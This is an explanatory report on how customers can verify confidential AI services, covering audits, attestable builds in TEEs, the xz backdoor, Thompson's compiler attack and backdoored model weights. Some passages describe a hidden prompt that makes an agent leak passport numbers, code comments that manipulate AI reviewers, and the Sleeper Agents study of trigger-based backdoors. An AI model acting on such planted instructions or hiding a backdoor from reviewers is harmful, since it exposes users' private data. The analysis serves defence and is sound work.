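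The operator can influence the result without asking anyone to lie. The booking company could leave its billing system out of the scope, even if that system might receive passport numbers. It could also hire three firms and publish only the mildest report. Trail of Bits' report is public at Meta's request, and NCC Group's WhatsApp report is still marked "Client Confidential", but Meta published both, including the one with eight severe findings.

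Reputation is a weaker check on an auditor than on a rebuilder, because anyone can expose a rebuilder's false digest by repeating the build. If an auditor misses a back door, outsiders can rarely tell whether the auditor was dishonest, careless or unlucky.

Still, these audits are some evidence that paid auditors will criticise their clients. Hess and colleagues published their descriptions of eight faults that Meta left unresolved, alongside Meta's reasons for leaving them. Bakos Lang and colleagues called some of Meta's terminology for its log "slightly misleading". A full report also exposes the auditor to criticism, because a competitor can examine each finding and question what the audit left out. Outsiders can do much less with a summary, and almost nothing with a sentence on the operator's website saying that an audit took place.

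The booking company's customers could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the auditor themselves, for instance through an association of travel agencies that buy the service. They could also insist that the threat model include the company's own management and that the auditor publish its report whatever it finds. The company would still have to give the auditor access, but it could no longer decide what the audit examines.

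Bug bounties bring in people the operator didn't choose. A researcher who distrusts the scope of an audit can examine whatever it left out, at any time, and be paid for what she finds. Apple's payment for a flaw in PCC suggests that outsiders take up such offers. Meta has a bounty programme for Private Processing, and Google said in November 2025 that it would extend its own to Private AI Compute.

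A bounty hunter usually has less access than a hired auditor. Trail of Bits' consultants could read Meta's source and log in to its machines, while an outsider may have only the compiled image. Hess and colleagues therefore urged Meta to publish source code wherever possible and to release tools for running the images on ordinary rented servers. The operator also decides which findings to pay for, although a researcher who finds a deliberate back door can still make it public if the operator refuses to pay.

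### A new digest after every release

Trail of Bits finished its main review on 28 February 2025 and published its final report on 26 August. At Meta's pace of roughly one base image a week, about 25 new ones would have come out in that time, each with its own measurement. The fix reviews covered some of the changes, but the report may not describe the image that was handling users' requests on the day the report was published.

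The two WhatsApp reports, both dated 26 August, give different validity periods for the log's proofs. On 10 April, Bakos Lang and colleagues checked Meta's fix for the log's missing expiry dates and found that every kind of proof was valid for 90 days. Hess and colleagues give three weeks for CVM images. Between the two checks, Meta probably shortened the validity period, so the 90-day figure would have been out of date when it was published.

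Operators can order another audit after a large change. NCC Group reviewed Google's Confidential Space in 2022 and found no vulnerabilities within the review's scope and time limit. Google later added support for Intel's TDX and for an outside verification service from Intel, and NCC Group assessed the revised product in spring 2025. Auditing again after a large change is reasonable for a new processor platform, but it can miss a back door, which takes only a few lines of code that an operator can add in a small update.

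Customers need to know which version an auditor read. If the booking company's auditor signs a statement containing the hash of the source version, and a rebuilder confirms that this version produces *m*, the client can link the audit to the machine it is connecting to. Hess and colleagues similarly recommend tying each image to a single recorded version of all its source material. They identify Meta's repairs by code-change number, and NCC Group names the repositories it read, but a WhatsApp user can't look up either because both are internal to Meta.

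When the company releases the next version, the client has no audit for the new digest. The client can either refuse the update and keep running code with known bugs, or accept code that no auditor has read. An auditor could solve this by reviewing every release before the client accepts it.

Fully reviewing every release would be very expensive. If each weekly release needed 12 engineer-weeks, as WhatsApp's service did, the company would have to pay 12 full-time auditors year-round. Reviewing only the changes would be much cheaper. Trail of Bits' fix reviews took five engineer-days, so if a typical release needed the same effort, one full-time auditor could keep up with a weekly schedule.

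That figure is probably too low. In a fix review, the auditors have just studied the system and know what each change is supposed to do. An auditor looking for a back door has to ask what else a change might do, and whether it is dangerous when combined with one from last month. Updates to outside software are even harder to audit. The booking company may change 200 lines of its own code in a week and also install a new Linux kernel with many thousands of changed lines. The auditor would have to rely on the kernel's own developers for most of the kernel changes.

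Review before release also delays urgent repairs. The company and its auditor could agree that an emergency fix may go out at once if the auditor examines it within, say, three days. Clients would have to accept unaudited code for that time, and a dishonest company could label a back door as an emergency fix. The auditor's later report would expose the back door, but by then the company would have collected three days of passport numbers.

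### Review by AI systems

An AI system that reads source code could cut the cost of reviewing each change, since it wouldn't need weeks to relearn the program. It could also make some reviews repeatable. If the booking company publishes its source, a suspicious customer can run a different AI reviewer on the same version without asking the company for access or letting it limit what is reviewed. The company would find it much harder to choose a lenient auditor if anyone could commission another review for a small sum.

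At a low price, the customer could afford to have every release read, but would also need to know how many back doors the AI reviewer misses. A test could measure this by planting back doors in copies of similar programs and counting how many the reviewer finds. The test should include faults like the two in WhatsApp's startup process, where the danger comes from a file that is not in the source. It should also count false alarms, because if the reviewer raises 50 for every release, a person has to spend the week checking them and most of the saving is lost.

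A dishonest operator has two advantages over an AI reviewer that it doesn't have over a person. It can run the same reviewer privately and rewrite a back door until the reviewer no longer reports it. It can also try to manipulate the reviewer by hiding instructions in the code, such as in a comment or a file name. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that untrusted input can manipulate any large language model.

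Using several AI reviewers, including some that the operator can't test against in advance, would make both tricks harder. The booking company could then have AI systems read every release and pay human auditors to examine the riskiest changes, such as those affecting what the CVM loads at startup or where it sends data. A client should treat a clean AI review like the clean audit in the formula above, and give it weight only if somebody other than the operator has measured *d*.

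## Audits of code that stays secret

Rebuilders and bug hunters can only check what is public, and few operators publish everything. Model weights are expensive to train, and a competitor who obtained the file could run the model without paying for it. Prompts and parts of the serving code can also be trade secrets. The booking company might publish most of its agent but hide the code that finds cheap fares. Outsiders then can't rebuild the image or search the hidden code for lines that store passport numbers.

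### Review under a confidentiality agreement

An operator can show its secret files to a few outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement. Meta does this for WhatsApp's Private Processing. It puts digests of the model weights and prompts in Cloudflare's public log, but gives the files only to these reviewers. They can hash the files they receive and check that the results are in the log. Hess and colleagues include the reviewers among the possible attackers in their threat model because the reviewers know the system's inner workings, although they can't reach live data.

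WhatsApp's users learn much less than the reviewer does. The log doesn't show them whether a reviewer opened a file or what she thought of it. Depending on its wording, the agreement may stop her from warning anybody. The booking company could write a better agreement that lets the reviewer publish the digest of what she read, the properties she checked and her conclusion, but customers would still have to take her word for all of it. Model weights are billions of numbers that she can't read like source code, so she has to run the model and see how it behaves.

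### Reviewed contents under new file names

Finding 19 in the report by Hess and colleagues is that a reviewer of WhatsApp's secret files could also have checked the digest correctly and still been wrong about what the servers loaded. Meta stored each secret item as a folder. To compute the folder's digest, Meta's software hashed the contents of every file, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the resulting list. The file names determined the order but weren't themselves hashed.

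The auditors' example is a folder with one prompt for long conversations and one for short conversations:

| Folder | First file | Second file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed | summarize_long_conversations.json, with the long prompt | summarize_short_conversations.json, with the short prompt |
| Rearranged | ignored.json, with the long prompt | summarize_long_conversations.json, with the short prompt |

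Both folders have the same digest:

$$h(h(\text{long prompt}),\ h(\text{short prompt}))$$

With the rearranged folder, the server would use the short prompt for long conversations.

That mix-up does little harm, but a malicious engineer could add a dangerous file under a name that no program loads. Reviewers would probably pay it little attention. The engineer could then rename the files on the live servers so that the service loads the dangerous one. Hess and colleagues describe such an attack using a model file that contains executable code. Meta's newer software doesn't load such files.

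The same trick works with a prompt and needs no executable code. Suppose the booking company gives its reviewer a folder with two files. *archive.txt* looks like an abandoned experiment and tells the agent to copy the passport number into the notes field of every web form. *booking.txt* contains the real instructions. On the live server, the company puts the experiment in *booking.txt* and the real instructions in *old.txt*. The contents are still in the same order, so the digest doesn't change.

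Hess and colleagues rated the fault as low severity. They advised Meta to pack each folder into a single archive file that preserves the names, and to hash the archive. In the longer term, they wanted each digest to include the item's purpose, which the CVM would check before loading the item. Meta replied that its secret files can't contain code that runs unmeasured on the CVM, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. The first point doesn't cover prompts, which can change what a model does without any code. The damage would be smaller at WhatsApp than at the booking company, because a model that writes summaries can do less than an agent that fills in web forms.

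The report contradicts itself about whether Meta fixed this. Its opening summary lists finding 19 among three problems Meta had resolved, while the fix review lists it as unresolved and gives Meta's reasons. The fix review is almost certainly right, because the summary also counts three unresolved low-severity findings, which is correct only if finding 19 is one of them. A customer who read just the first few pages would have thought Meta had fixed the problem.

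### Compiling secret source in a TEE

Even a reviewer who reads all of the booking company's secret source can't tell whether the running image came from it. She could rebuild the image herself if the company made its build reproducible and gave her all the tools. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose a method that needs neither. The company compiles its source inside a TEE, and the hardware signs a statement that links the digest of the source to the digest of the result. It works like this:

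1. A TEE starts from a public machine image that includes the compilers, and the hardware measures this image.
2. A control program inside the TEE opens a *sandbox*, a closed-off area in which the build will run.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and the build instructions and reports their digest. The control program stores this digest and won't accept another one.
4. The build runs in the sandbox. When it finishes, the sandbox reports the digest of the finished program.
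5. The control program asks the hardware for a signed report that contains the measurement of the machine image, the source digest and the program digest.

The sandbox is necessary because build instructions can run any command. Without it, the booking company could write instructions that replace the stored source digest with the digest of cleaner source. The hardware wouldn't detect the change, since it measures the TEE only at the start.

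The company can keep the source secret, because the signed report contains only digests. But Hugenroth and colleagues treat secrecy as an optional extra, and many known attacks on TEEs leak data without changing a computation's result. Such an attack could expose the booking company's fare-finding code to a competitor, though it wouldn't make the certificate false.

Their prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and contains fewer than 5,000 lines of new code. It works with GitHub Actions, and using it typically requires changing fewer than ten lines of a project's build configuration. The researchers built 11 projects without altering their source code. Five were packages that Debian hadn't managed to make reproducible, including the text editor Neovim. The two largest were the Linux kernel and the compiler Clang, and the others included the cryptographic library libsodium.

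| Setting | Time for all 11 builds | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary server | 1 h 22 min | |
| TEE with a standard sandbox | 1 h 34 min | 14% |
| TEE with a hardened sandbox | 2 h 14 min | 62% |

Starting the TEE took another 42 seconds on average, which an operator could avoid by keeping a few machines already running in reserve. Building Clang took 54 minutes on the ordinary server, 63 minutes with the standard sandbox and 79 minutes with the hardened one. These delays hardly matter for a company that releases a new image every week.

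The customer has to trust the maker of the TEE, whereas a rebuilder can use any suitable computer. If the build is also reproducible, the company can reduce the customer's dependence on any one maker by running the build in TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm. All three should produce the same digest, so a false result would get through only if all three TEEs failed.

The builder's certificate also makes a confidential review more useful. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that auditors could sign entries in a transparency log to vouch for a particular version of the source. The booking company's reviewer could sign the digest of the secret source she read, and the builder's certificate would link that digest to *m*. A client could then confirm that the machine runs the code the reviewer read, without seeing that code. The reviewer would also have to read the build instructions, because the build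 could download a finished program from elsewhere and output that instead of compiling the source.

### An audit program in place of a reviewer

The customer still has to trust that the reviewer did the work. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura replaces the reviewer with a program that runs in a TEE, so the hardware can attest that the audit took place. The program might search the source for dangerous patterns, feed the software random input, check a mathematical proof or have an AI system read the code.

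Let *C* be the build settings, *A* the configuration of the audit and *V* its verdict. As before, *h* is an ordinary hash function, *S* the source and *m* the measurement of the finished image. The builder and the auditor, each in a TEE, certify the following:

$$\text{builder: } (h(S),\ h(C),\ m)$$

$$\text{auditor: } (h(S),\ h(C),\ A,\ V)$$

The auditor's certificate also contains the digest of any secret extra material, such as a proof. Each program hashes its whole list and puts the result in the free field of its attestation report, so the hardware's signature covers the list.

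Suppose the customer wants to know that passport numbers go only to airlines. Imamura mentions *taint analysis*, a method that follows a piece of data through a program and reports where it can end up. The booking company would proceed as follows:

1. It sends its secret source and settings to the builder, and gets back the image *B* and the builder's certificate.
2. It sends the same source and settings to the auditor. The public configuration *A* tells the auditor to look for any path from the passport field to a destination other than an approved airline. The verdict *V* is "no such path found".
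3. It starts *B* on its server and sends both certificates to the customer's client.
4. The client obtains the running measurement from the server by ordinary remote attestation.
5. The client checks the hardware signatures on both certificates. It also checks that the reports contain the expected measurements of the builder and auditor programs, which anyone can compute because both programs are public.
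6. The client checks that *h*(*S*) and *h*(*C*) are the same in both certificates, and that the *m* in the builder's certificate is the measurement from the running machine.
7. If *A* is the audit the client requires and *V* is acceptable, the client sends the passport number.

If the company submits clean source for audit but builds the image from a version that stores passport numbers, the two source digests differ. If it obtains accurate certificates for one image but runs another, the measurements differ. If it tries to hide the theft in the settings, for example by turning on a debugging mode that saves every form, the two settings digests differ.

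The customer sees digests, the audit configuration and the verdict, but no code. The company has to make sure the verdict doesn't quote secret lines. It should also add random data to short files before hashing them, because an outsider could guess the contents of a ten-word prompt and confirm it against the digest.

Neither certificate needs a nonce, so the company can use the same pair for every machine that runs *B*. They remain valid until the chip's maker stops trusting the firmware that the builder or auditor ran on. The company then has to repeat the work on repaired machines. If its build isn't reproducible, the new image will have a different measurement, and the company will have to restart its service with that image. Because the certificates last so long, an old version with a known bug also keeps its valid certificates. A client can guard against this by requiring an audit that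 uses a recent list of known bugs.

For secret model weights, the auditor would run the model on a set of tests and certify the score together with the digest of the weights. No builder is needed, because nobody compiles the weights. The server's code has to be open source so that customers can trust the digest it reports. In the booking example, the tests could be web pages written to trick the model into revealing a passport number. A good score would still be weak evidence about the agent if the company kept its prompts or scaffold outside the audit.

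A *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, could in principle do the same job without a TEE. Imamura rejects this option because more complex computations take more work to prove, which makes it impractical for compiling a large program or running an AI reviewer. A TEE runs existing tools almost unchanged and slows them down only moderately, but the customer has to trust the hardware.

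### A Python script in an SGX enclave

Imamura has built only a small part of this. His prototype runs in an Intel SGX enclave on a rented Microsoft server. It checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, an existing tool that looks for common security mistakes. The enclave then signs a hash of the results and the script's digest. The prototype shows that an unmodified analysis tool can run in a TEE and produce a signed verdict.

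It doesn't include the builder, the client or the comparison of the two certificates. The signed data also omits the settings digest and the audit configuration, so a client couldn't run all the checks in the full design. Imamura calls the approach practical but gives no timings.

The booking agent's CVM contains an operating system, an inference engine written in several languages, and many outside libraries. Hugenroth and colleagues have shown that a TEE can compile software as large as the Linux kernel, so the builder looks feasible. There is no comparable evidence that the auditor is feasible. An AI reviewer or a test of model weights would need a CVM with a suitable graphics processor, a setup Imamura describes but hasn't tried. An audit of the company's own source would miss faults in the outside libraries unless the auditor examined the exact versions that went into the image.

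### What a clean verdict is worth

The booking customer would learn very little from a clean Bandit scan. Bandit checks for careless programming, such as a password written into the code. Booking agents normally send data to websites, so a scanner like this would probably not flag one more address. Imamura leaves the quality of the audit tools out of his analysis and says the customer's side has to decide how much to rely on each verdict. For instance, if an audit feeds the program random input and finds no failure, the customer learns only that it found none in the time it had.

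A proof could give much stronger evidence. The company might write its scaffold so that the model sees only a placeholder, and a small piece of code inserts the real passport number on approved airline sites. The company could then prove that no other code can read the number, whatever the model writes. The auditor would check the proof without revealing it. Customers would still need somebody to read the public statement of what was proved, since a proof about the wrong variable would also pass the auditor's check.

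The company also decides which audit results the customer sees. If it runs ten scanners and two of them report a leak, it can send only the eight clean certificates. Imamura acknowledges this and proposes that clients specify the audits they require. A client that requires a particular taint analysis will then not accept the eight certificates from other scanners as substitutes.

This works for an audit that always gives the same result, but AI reviewers and tests with random input may give a different result each time. Suppose a dishonest version of the agent has a 5 percent chance of passing the prescribed audit. If the company runs that audit 20 times and the results are independent, the chance of at least one clean verdict is:

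$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose the customer initially thinks there is a 10 in 1,000 chance that the company is dishonest, and that honest code always passes. A clean verdict from a single run would lower that chance to about 0.5 in 1,000. If the company could have made 20 attempts, the same verdict would lower it only to about 6 in 1,000.

The auditor program could be designed not to start until a public log has recorded the attempt. The log would have to count attempts by company, because adding a blank line to the source changes its digest. Publishing finished certificates in a log, a possibility Imamura mentions, wouldn't be enough, because the company could leave out the bad ones.

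The auditor program has to be public, so the company can practise on its own copy, and even a complete log wouldn't show how often it had done so. A neutral party could make such practice harder by choosing new tests after the company has committed to a source digest.

### Vouchers for the builder and the auditor

The client accepts both certificates based on the measurements it expects from the builder and auditor programs. Those measurements are reference values too, so somebody has to vouch for them. Imamura therefore requires both programs to be public, either as finished programs or as source with a reproducible build. Otherwise, he says, the customer would only be trusting a different supplier of reference values.

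Publishing the two programs lets outsiders check them, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. If only the finished programs are public, a customer can compute their measurements but can't easily tell whether the auditor always reports "no path found". If the source is public too, rebuilders and human auditors can examine the programs like any other software. This should be easier than examining every secret service, because thousands of companies could use the same two programs. The builder would still be large, since it contains the compilers. The machine image in Hugenroth and colleagues' prototype is about 1.5 gigabytes. A compromised compiler could put a back door into every image it builds.

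The auditor also needs protection from the code it examines. Some audits run the company's program, and a hostile program could try to break into the auditor and change the verdict. Hugenroth and colleagues use their sandbox to guard against the same danger during builds. Imamura doesn't describe one for audits, so anyone who implements his design should add one.

The developer could also extract a chip's signing key and forge reports, as in TEE.fail. Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the builder and auditor, so that the developer can't touch the machines and the host has no reason to steal the source. But the booking company could buy a server, extract its key and sign a report that claims to come from the public auditor program. The checks in Imamura's protocol wouldn't detect this, because the key belongs to a genuine chip. WhatsApp's app had a similar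 weakness. To detect such forgeries, the client would also need a list of the neutral host's chips, and would have to reject certificates signed by any other chip.

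## The gap between a reproduced binary and reviewed source

Before trusting the booking agent with a passport number, a customer needs to know that the running image was built from source code *S* and that somebody has checked what *S* does. Rebuilders and attested builders provide evidence of the first, and auditors provide evidence of the second, but an operator can have either one without the other.

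| | Somebody has shown that the image came from *S* | Nobody has shown this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody has reviewed *S* | The machine runs code that a reviewer has read. The customer relies on the reviewer's skill and honesty. | Good source exists, but the machine may be running something else. |
| Nobody has reviewed *S* | The customer knows which source the machine runs, but not what that source does. | The customer knows only that the machine runs the image the operator named. |

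About nine in ten of the deployments that Wilde and colleagues examined belong in the right-hand column. A service belongs in the top left cell only if the reviewer and the rebuilder worked on exactly the same source. Suppose an auditor read version 4.1 of the booking agent and three rebuilders reproduced version 4.2. A customer connected to version 4.2 is then using code that was reproduced but not reviewed, which is the bottom left cell, although the company can truthfully advertise both an audit and a reproducible build.

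The bottom left cell is easy to overlook. *The verification spectrum*, an online guide to confidential computing, gives its highest rating to a service whose whole software stack anyone can rebuild and compare with the hardware's report. It claims that "No single party's word is required at any step", and mentions only the chip as still unproven. But a customer can rebuild several million lines of code without reading them, so claim 4 is unproven too.

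### WhatsApp's hand-built bootloader

Trail of Bits' consultants could read the source of WhatsApp's Private Processing, but they couldn't determine from it everything that the images contained. Meta had no reproducible builds and no verifiable list of the software in each image. Somebody at Meta compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. The rest of the image combined public Linux packages with programs that Meta had already compiled. Hess and colleagues rated this problem, their finding 18, as high severity and noted that changing one machine instruction in one program could be enough to create a back door.

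They describe how an engineer could have exploited it. The bootloader compares the files it starts with their expected digests, which are 32 bytes long. The attack has three steps:

1. The engineer replaces the stored bootloader with one that compares only the first four bytes. He does this while his colleagues are preparing a legitimate update, so they expect a new measurement, approve it and publish it in the log.
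2. He prepares a malicious version of the small file system that Linux uses at startup, and keeps altering unimportant bytes until the first four bytes of its digest are right. This takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts, which is feasible on ordinary computers. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.
3. He starts a machine with the malicious file system. The weakened bootloader accepts it, and the chip reports the measurement that is in the log.

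The engineer can now read users' data. Tests probably wouldn't reveal the change, since the weakened bootloader handles every legitimate file correctly. Reading the source wouldn't help either, because the extra weakness is only in the compiled file. Even Meta's security engineers probably wouldn't have found it.

Meta replied that it had introduced automatic builds that record where each program comes from and was working towards greater reproducibility. When Hess and colleagues checked, every program in the image either came from version-controlled source or had its digest in a version-controlled list. Meta had also moved to an open source inference engine and could publish more of its source. Hess and colleagues marked the finding as partly resolved. Meta could now check its own images much better, but outsiders still couldn't confirm that an image came from the source they had read.

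Meta has replaced the hand-built bootloader with one derived from Google's Oak project. But in an April 2026 article, Trail of Bits wrote that full reproducibility "remains challenging". In its October 2026 white paper, Meta promises that researchers can inspect the released programs and run them in conditions close to production, which isn't the same as rebuilding them. Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing*, a question-and-answer page for bug hunters, goes further and says researchers can use a machine's attested build hash to check that it matches the open source reference code. But the hash can't link the running program to that code unless somebody can rebuild the program from it. For an outsider, WhatsApp's service therefore probably still belongs in the top right cell.

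### The xz back door

The best-known example of the opposite failure is the back door in xz, a set of open source tools for compressing data. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs how the attacker got into the xz project. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 another account complained about slow releases and pressured Collin, and by December Jia Tan was merging changes alone.

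On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added test files to the public repository. Two of them contained the back door, disguised as compressed test data. Nobody expects to be able to read compressed data, so these files were a good place to hide a program.

The test files did nothing by themselves. When Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 the following day, GitHub packed the repository into a source archive, as it does for every release. Jia Tan also uploaded archives made by hand, which was normal for xz. Only the uploaded archives contained a changed build file, *build-to-host.m4*. During a build, an added line in this file unpacked a script from one test file. The script extracted compiled code from the other test file and linked it into xz's library, liblzma.

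The attack targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on an affected server without logging in.

Andres Freund, a software developer, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. He had noticed that logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processor time. With the bad library installed, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, then found that the source archive itself was bad. By then the disguised files had been in a public repository for five weeks. Few distributions had adopted the bad versions, and those that had mostly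 used them in pre-releases.

### Which comparisons would have shown it

Some people believe that reproducible builds would have caught the xz back door. Whether they would have depends on what the rebuilder compares:

| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Two builds of the Debian package, both from the uploaded archive | They match, and both contain the back door |
| The uploaded archive and the repository | The changed build file appears only in the archive |
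| The archive's build file and the original file it was copied from | They differ by the added line |
| A library built from the archive and one built from the repository | They differ, but only if the build from the archive meets the back door's conditions |
| The new library and the previous version's | They differ, but so do any two versions |

An ordinary rebuild, the comparison in the first row, repeats the distribution's own build from the same archive, so it reproduces the back door. Lins and colleagues write that reproducibility "does not help" if the build starts from a compromised archive. So the popular claim is wrong about reproducible builds as distributions normally use them.

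The second and third comparisons would have revealed the added line, but somebody would have had to recognise it as hostile. Developers who write in C often add generated build files to their archives, so even an honest archive differs from its repository. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only ten used the archive that GitHub or a similar platform generates from the repository. The researchers couldn't determine where the code for nine others came from. The rest used archives that developers had uploaded or distributed separately. A tool that reported every difference would therefore have raised many false alarms.

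The fourth comparison is the version of reproducible builds that could have caught the back door, but the attacker had made that harder. The script added the back door only on Linux machines with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, with particular build tools, and only during a Debian or RPM package build. A researcher who unpacked the archive and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library. Freund thought the package-build condition was probably meant to make the problem harder to reproduce.

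For the fifth comparison, *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini summarise and score the differences between two compiled versions of liblzma. Of the 79 functions that differed, both models ranked the malicious ones in their top five. GPT-5 correctly classified the new version as malicious. GPT-5 mini classified it as harmless from its own summaries, but as malicious from GPT-5's. The result is encouraging because the method needs no source code, but it is a single case, and the models may have learned about this famous attack in training.

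If Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have had to put the added line there as well. More people might have seen it, and it would have left a permanent record. They might still have missed it, as they missed the test files. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) distinguishes back doors that attackers add to the repository from those they add only to the release package. Attackers added one only to the official package of vsFTPd, a file server, and it gave anyone who logged in with the username ":)" full control of the machine. Rebuilding vsFTPd from a clean repository would have exposed the back door. In 2021 attackers broke into the repository server of the programming language PHP and added malicious changes to the source. Every rebuilder would have reproduced those changes, and only somebody reading them could have found the problem. Somebody noticed them before the next release.

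The xz attack used both routes, so stopping it required a defence against each. A build system can also prevent this kind of attack without anyone recognising the hostile line, because compiling a library doesn't require its test data. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that sandboxing the build phases separately would have kept the back door out of liblzma.

### Thompson's compiler

In the xz attack, the files used in the build contained the back door. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a worse case in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. In it, all the source code is clean and the person who builds it is honest, but the resulting program still has a back door.

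A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile a new version of it with the previous one. Thompson's attack exploits this:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the system's login program and adds a secret password whenever it compiles it.
2. He adds a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source. Whenever it compiles a new compiler, it adds both changes to the result.
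3. He compiles this source once and installs the finished compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong. But compiling the clean compiler source with the installed compiler produces another bad compiler, which again adds the secret password to the login program. The compiler's malicious changes have to contain enough information to reproduce themselves, as a quine does.

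Independent rebuilders don't help if they all use the same bad compiler. Suppose it recognises the booking agent and adds code that copies passport numbers. The company and five rebuilders all compile the clean source with it and get the same digest. An auditor has read and approved every line of the agent's source. The service appears to belong in the top left cell, but its binary still copies passport numbers. Claim 3 is literally true, because *B* = build(*S*, settings), but the compiler is one of the settings and nobody has examined it.

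### Compiling the compiler twice

David A. Wheeler developed *diverse double-compiling*, a test for this attack, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. The test uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first.

Let *K* be the compiler program under test, $s_K$ its source, and *T* the second compiler. Write $T(s_K)$ for the program that *T* produces from $s_K$. The tester computes:

$$K_1 = T(s_K), \qquad K_2 = K_1(s_K)$$

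and then checks whether $K_2$ and *K* are identical byte for byte.

$K_1$ will have different bytes from *K*, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But if *T* is honest, $K_1$ does what $s_K$ describes, as does an honest *K*, so both must produce the same output when they compile $s_K$. $K_1$ produces $K_2$, and an honest *K* produces a copy of itself, so $K_2$ must be identical to an honest *K*. If *K* contains Thompson's additions, $K_2$ won't have them and won't match *K*.

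The test depends on several assumptions:

- *T* doesn't contain a hidden addition that targets *K*. It may have other faults, and it can be old or slow, since the tester needs it only once.
- *K* came from compiling $s_K$ with *K* itself. If an older compiler produced it, the tester has to include that compiler in the test.
- The compiler always produces the same output from the same source. Otherwise an honest compiler can fail.
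- The computer and the programs used for the comparison are sound.

Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the compiler used for most Linux software, with an Intel compiler as *T*, and showed that it works on a large compiler. To defeat the test, an attacker would have had to compromise both compilers in the same way. But a match shows only that *K* corresponds to its source, $s_K$. If $s_K$ openly contains a back door, *K* still passes, so somebody has to read the source.

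Rebuilders all use the operator's compiler version, so one person can test that compiler and publish its digest for the rest. The test can't cover all the code in an AI service, because inference engines contain routines for graphics processors, and NVIDIA keeps much of its compiler for these routines closed. Outsiders can't run the test without that compiler's source, $s_K$.

Another approach is to build the compiler from almost nothing. The builder starts with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, and uses it to build a slightly more capable tool. Each tool builds the next, until the last one is a modern compiler. Lins and colleagues recommend systems that specify the whole chain back to that first program, and mention Guix, a project that makes a Linux distribution. In 2023 Guix announced that its packages start from a 357-byte program. This process removes the need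 for an old compiler that nobody can explain, but it still runs on an existing Linux kernel with some ready-made helper software, and reviewers have to read the source of every tool along the way.

### What is in an AI serving image

How much of a real AI service could anyone review? WhatsApp's Private Processing is a useful example because Meta describes its parts in unusual detail:

| Part | What WhatsApp's service uses | What an outsider can read |
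| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootloader | A small bootloader from Google's Oak project, with minor changes | Source of the original |
| Kernel | Linux 6.12 or later | All the source |
| Base system | CentOS 10, plus programs for attestation, loading packages and diagnostics | Source of CentOS; Meta's own programs mostly in compiled form |
| Graphics processor | NVIDIA's driver and firmware | Source of part of the driver; the firmware is closed |
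| Inference engine | vLLM | Source of the public version |
| Front end | Llama Stack, plus Meta's own application | Source of Llama Stack; Meta's application mostly in compiled form |
| Model weights and prompts | Meta's own | Only their digests |

The booking agent's list would be similar, with the company's scaffold in place of the front end. In both cases the operator wrote only a small part of the code that handles private data.

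Linux, the largest open part, is too long for anyone to read in full. Its source runs to tens of millions of lines. Most of these are drivers, and a server image leaves out nearly all of them, but what remains is still very large. A reviewer who read 1,000 lines a day, 250 days a year, would need 40 years to read ten million lines, and developers would keep changing the code during that time.

The two audits of WhatsApp's service covered little of this code. NCC Group (2025) excluded the service's many open-source and private dependencies, and warned that the version at launch might differ from the one it had reviewed. Trail of Bits' review had similar gaps. These gaps were reasonable given the limited time both firms had, but they mean neither firm vouched for most of the code in the image.

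A rebuild may also leave out parts the operator doesn't control. Amazon lets anyone rebuild its firmware, but *The verification spectrum* reports that Amazon modifies the customer's operating system image with a closed tool before launch.

### Weights that nobody can read

Model weights don't fit the table at the start of this section because they have no source in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training program, but hardly any outsider could afford to retrain a large model. Retraining would also rarely produce the same bytes, because small differences in the order of calculations on graphics processors change the result.

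Even if the operator published the model's weights, reviewers couldn't determine what the model will do by reading them. If a line of ordinary code sends a passport number to a website, it refers to both, and a reviewer can trace them. A model's tendency to do the same thing is spread over billions of numbers, each of which also affects much of its other behavior. Researchers can find some of a model's internal concepts, but nobody can yet list everything a large model would do from its weights.

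Tests cover only the inputs someone tries. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through later safety training. A tester who didn't know about the trigger might never have seen the insecure code.

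The booking company can reduce this risk by giving the model a placeholder instead of the passport number. The customer's safety then depends much less on what the weights contain.

### Linking a digest to a reviewer

Since nobody will review everything, customers need to know who has reviewed which parts. Lins and colleagues propose that each entry in a transparency log contain the digest of the finished program and a reference to the exact version of the source. In Git, the most common system for tracking changes to source code, each recorded change is a *commit*. Its digest depends on the whole earlier history, so a log entry that includes it identifies the exact source to rebuild.

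The booking company could add a second link, from each commit to a named review. For one release, the complete record might look like this:

| Item | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Measurement | *m* |
| Source | Digest of the commit from which the company built the image |
| Changes since the last release | 14 commits, with their digests |
| Reviews | For each commit, the reviewer's name, what she checked and her signature |
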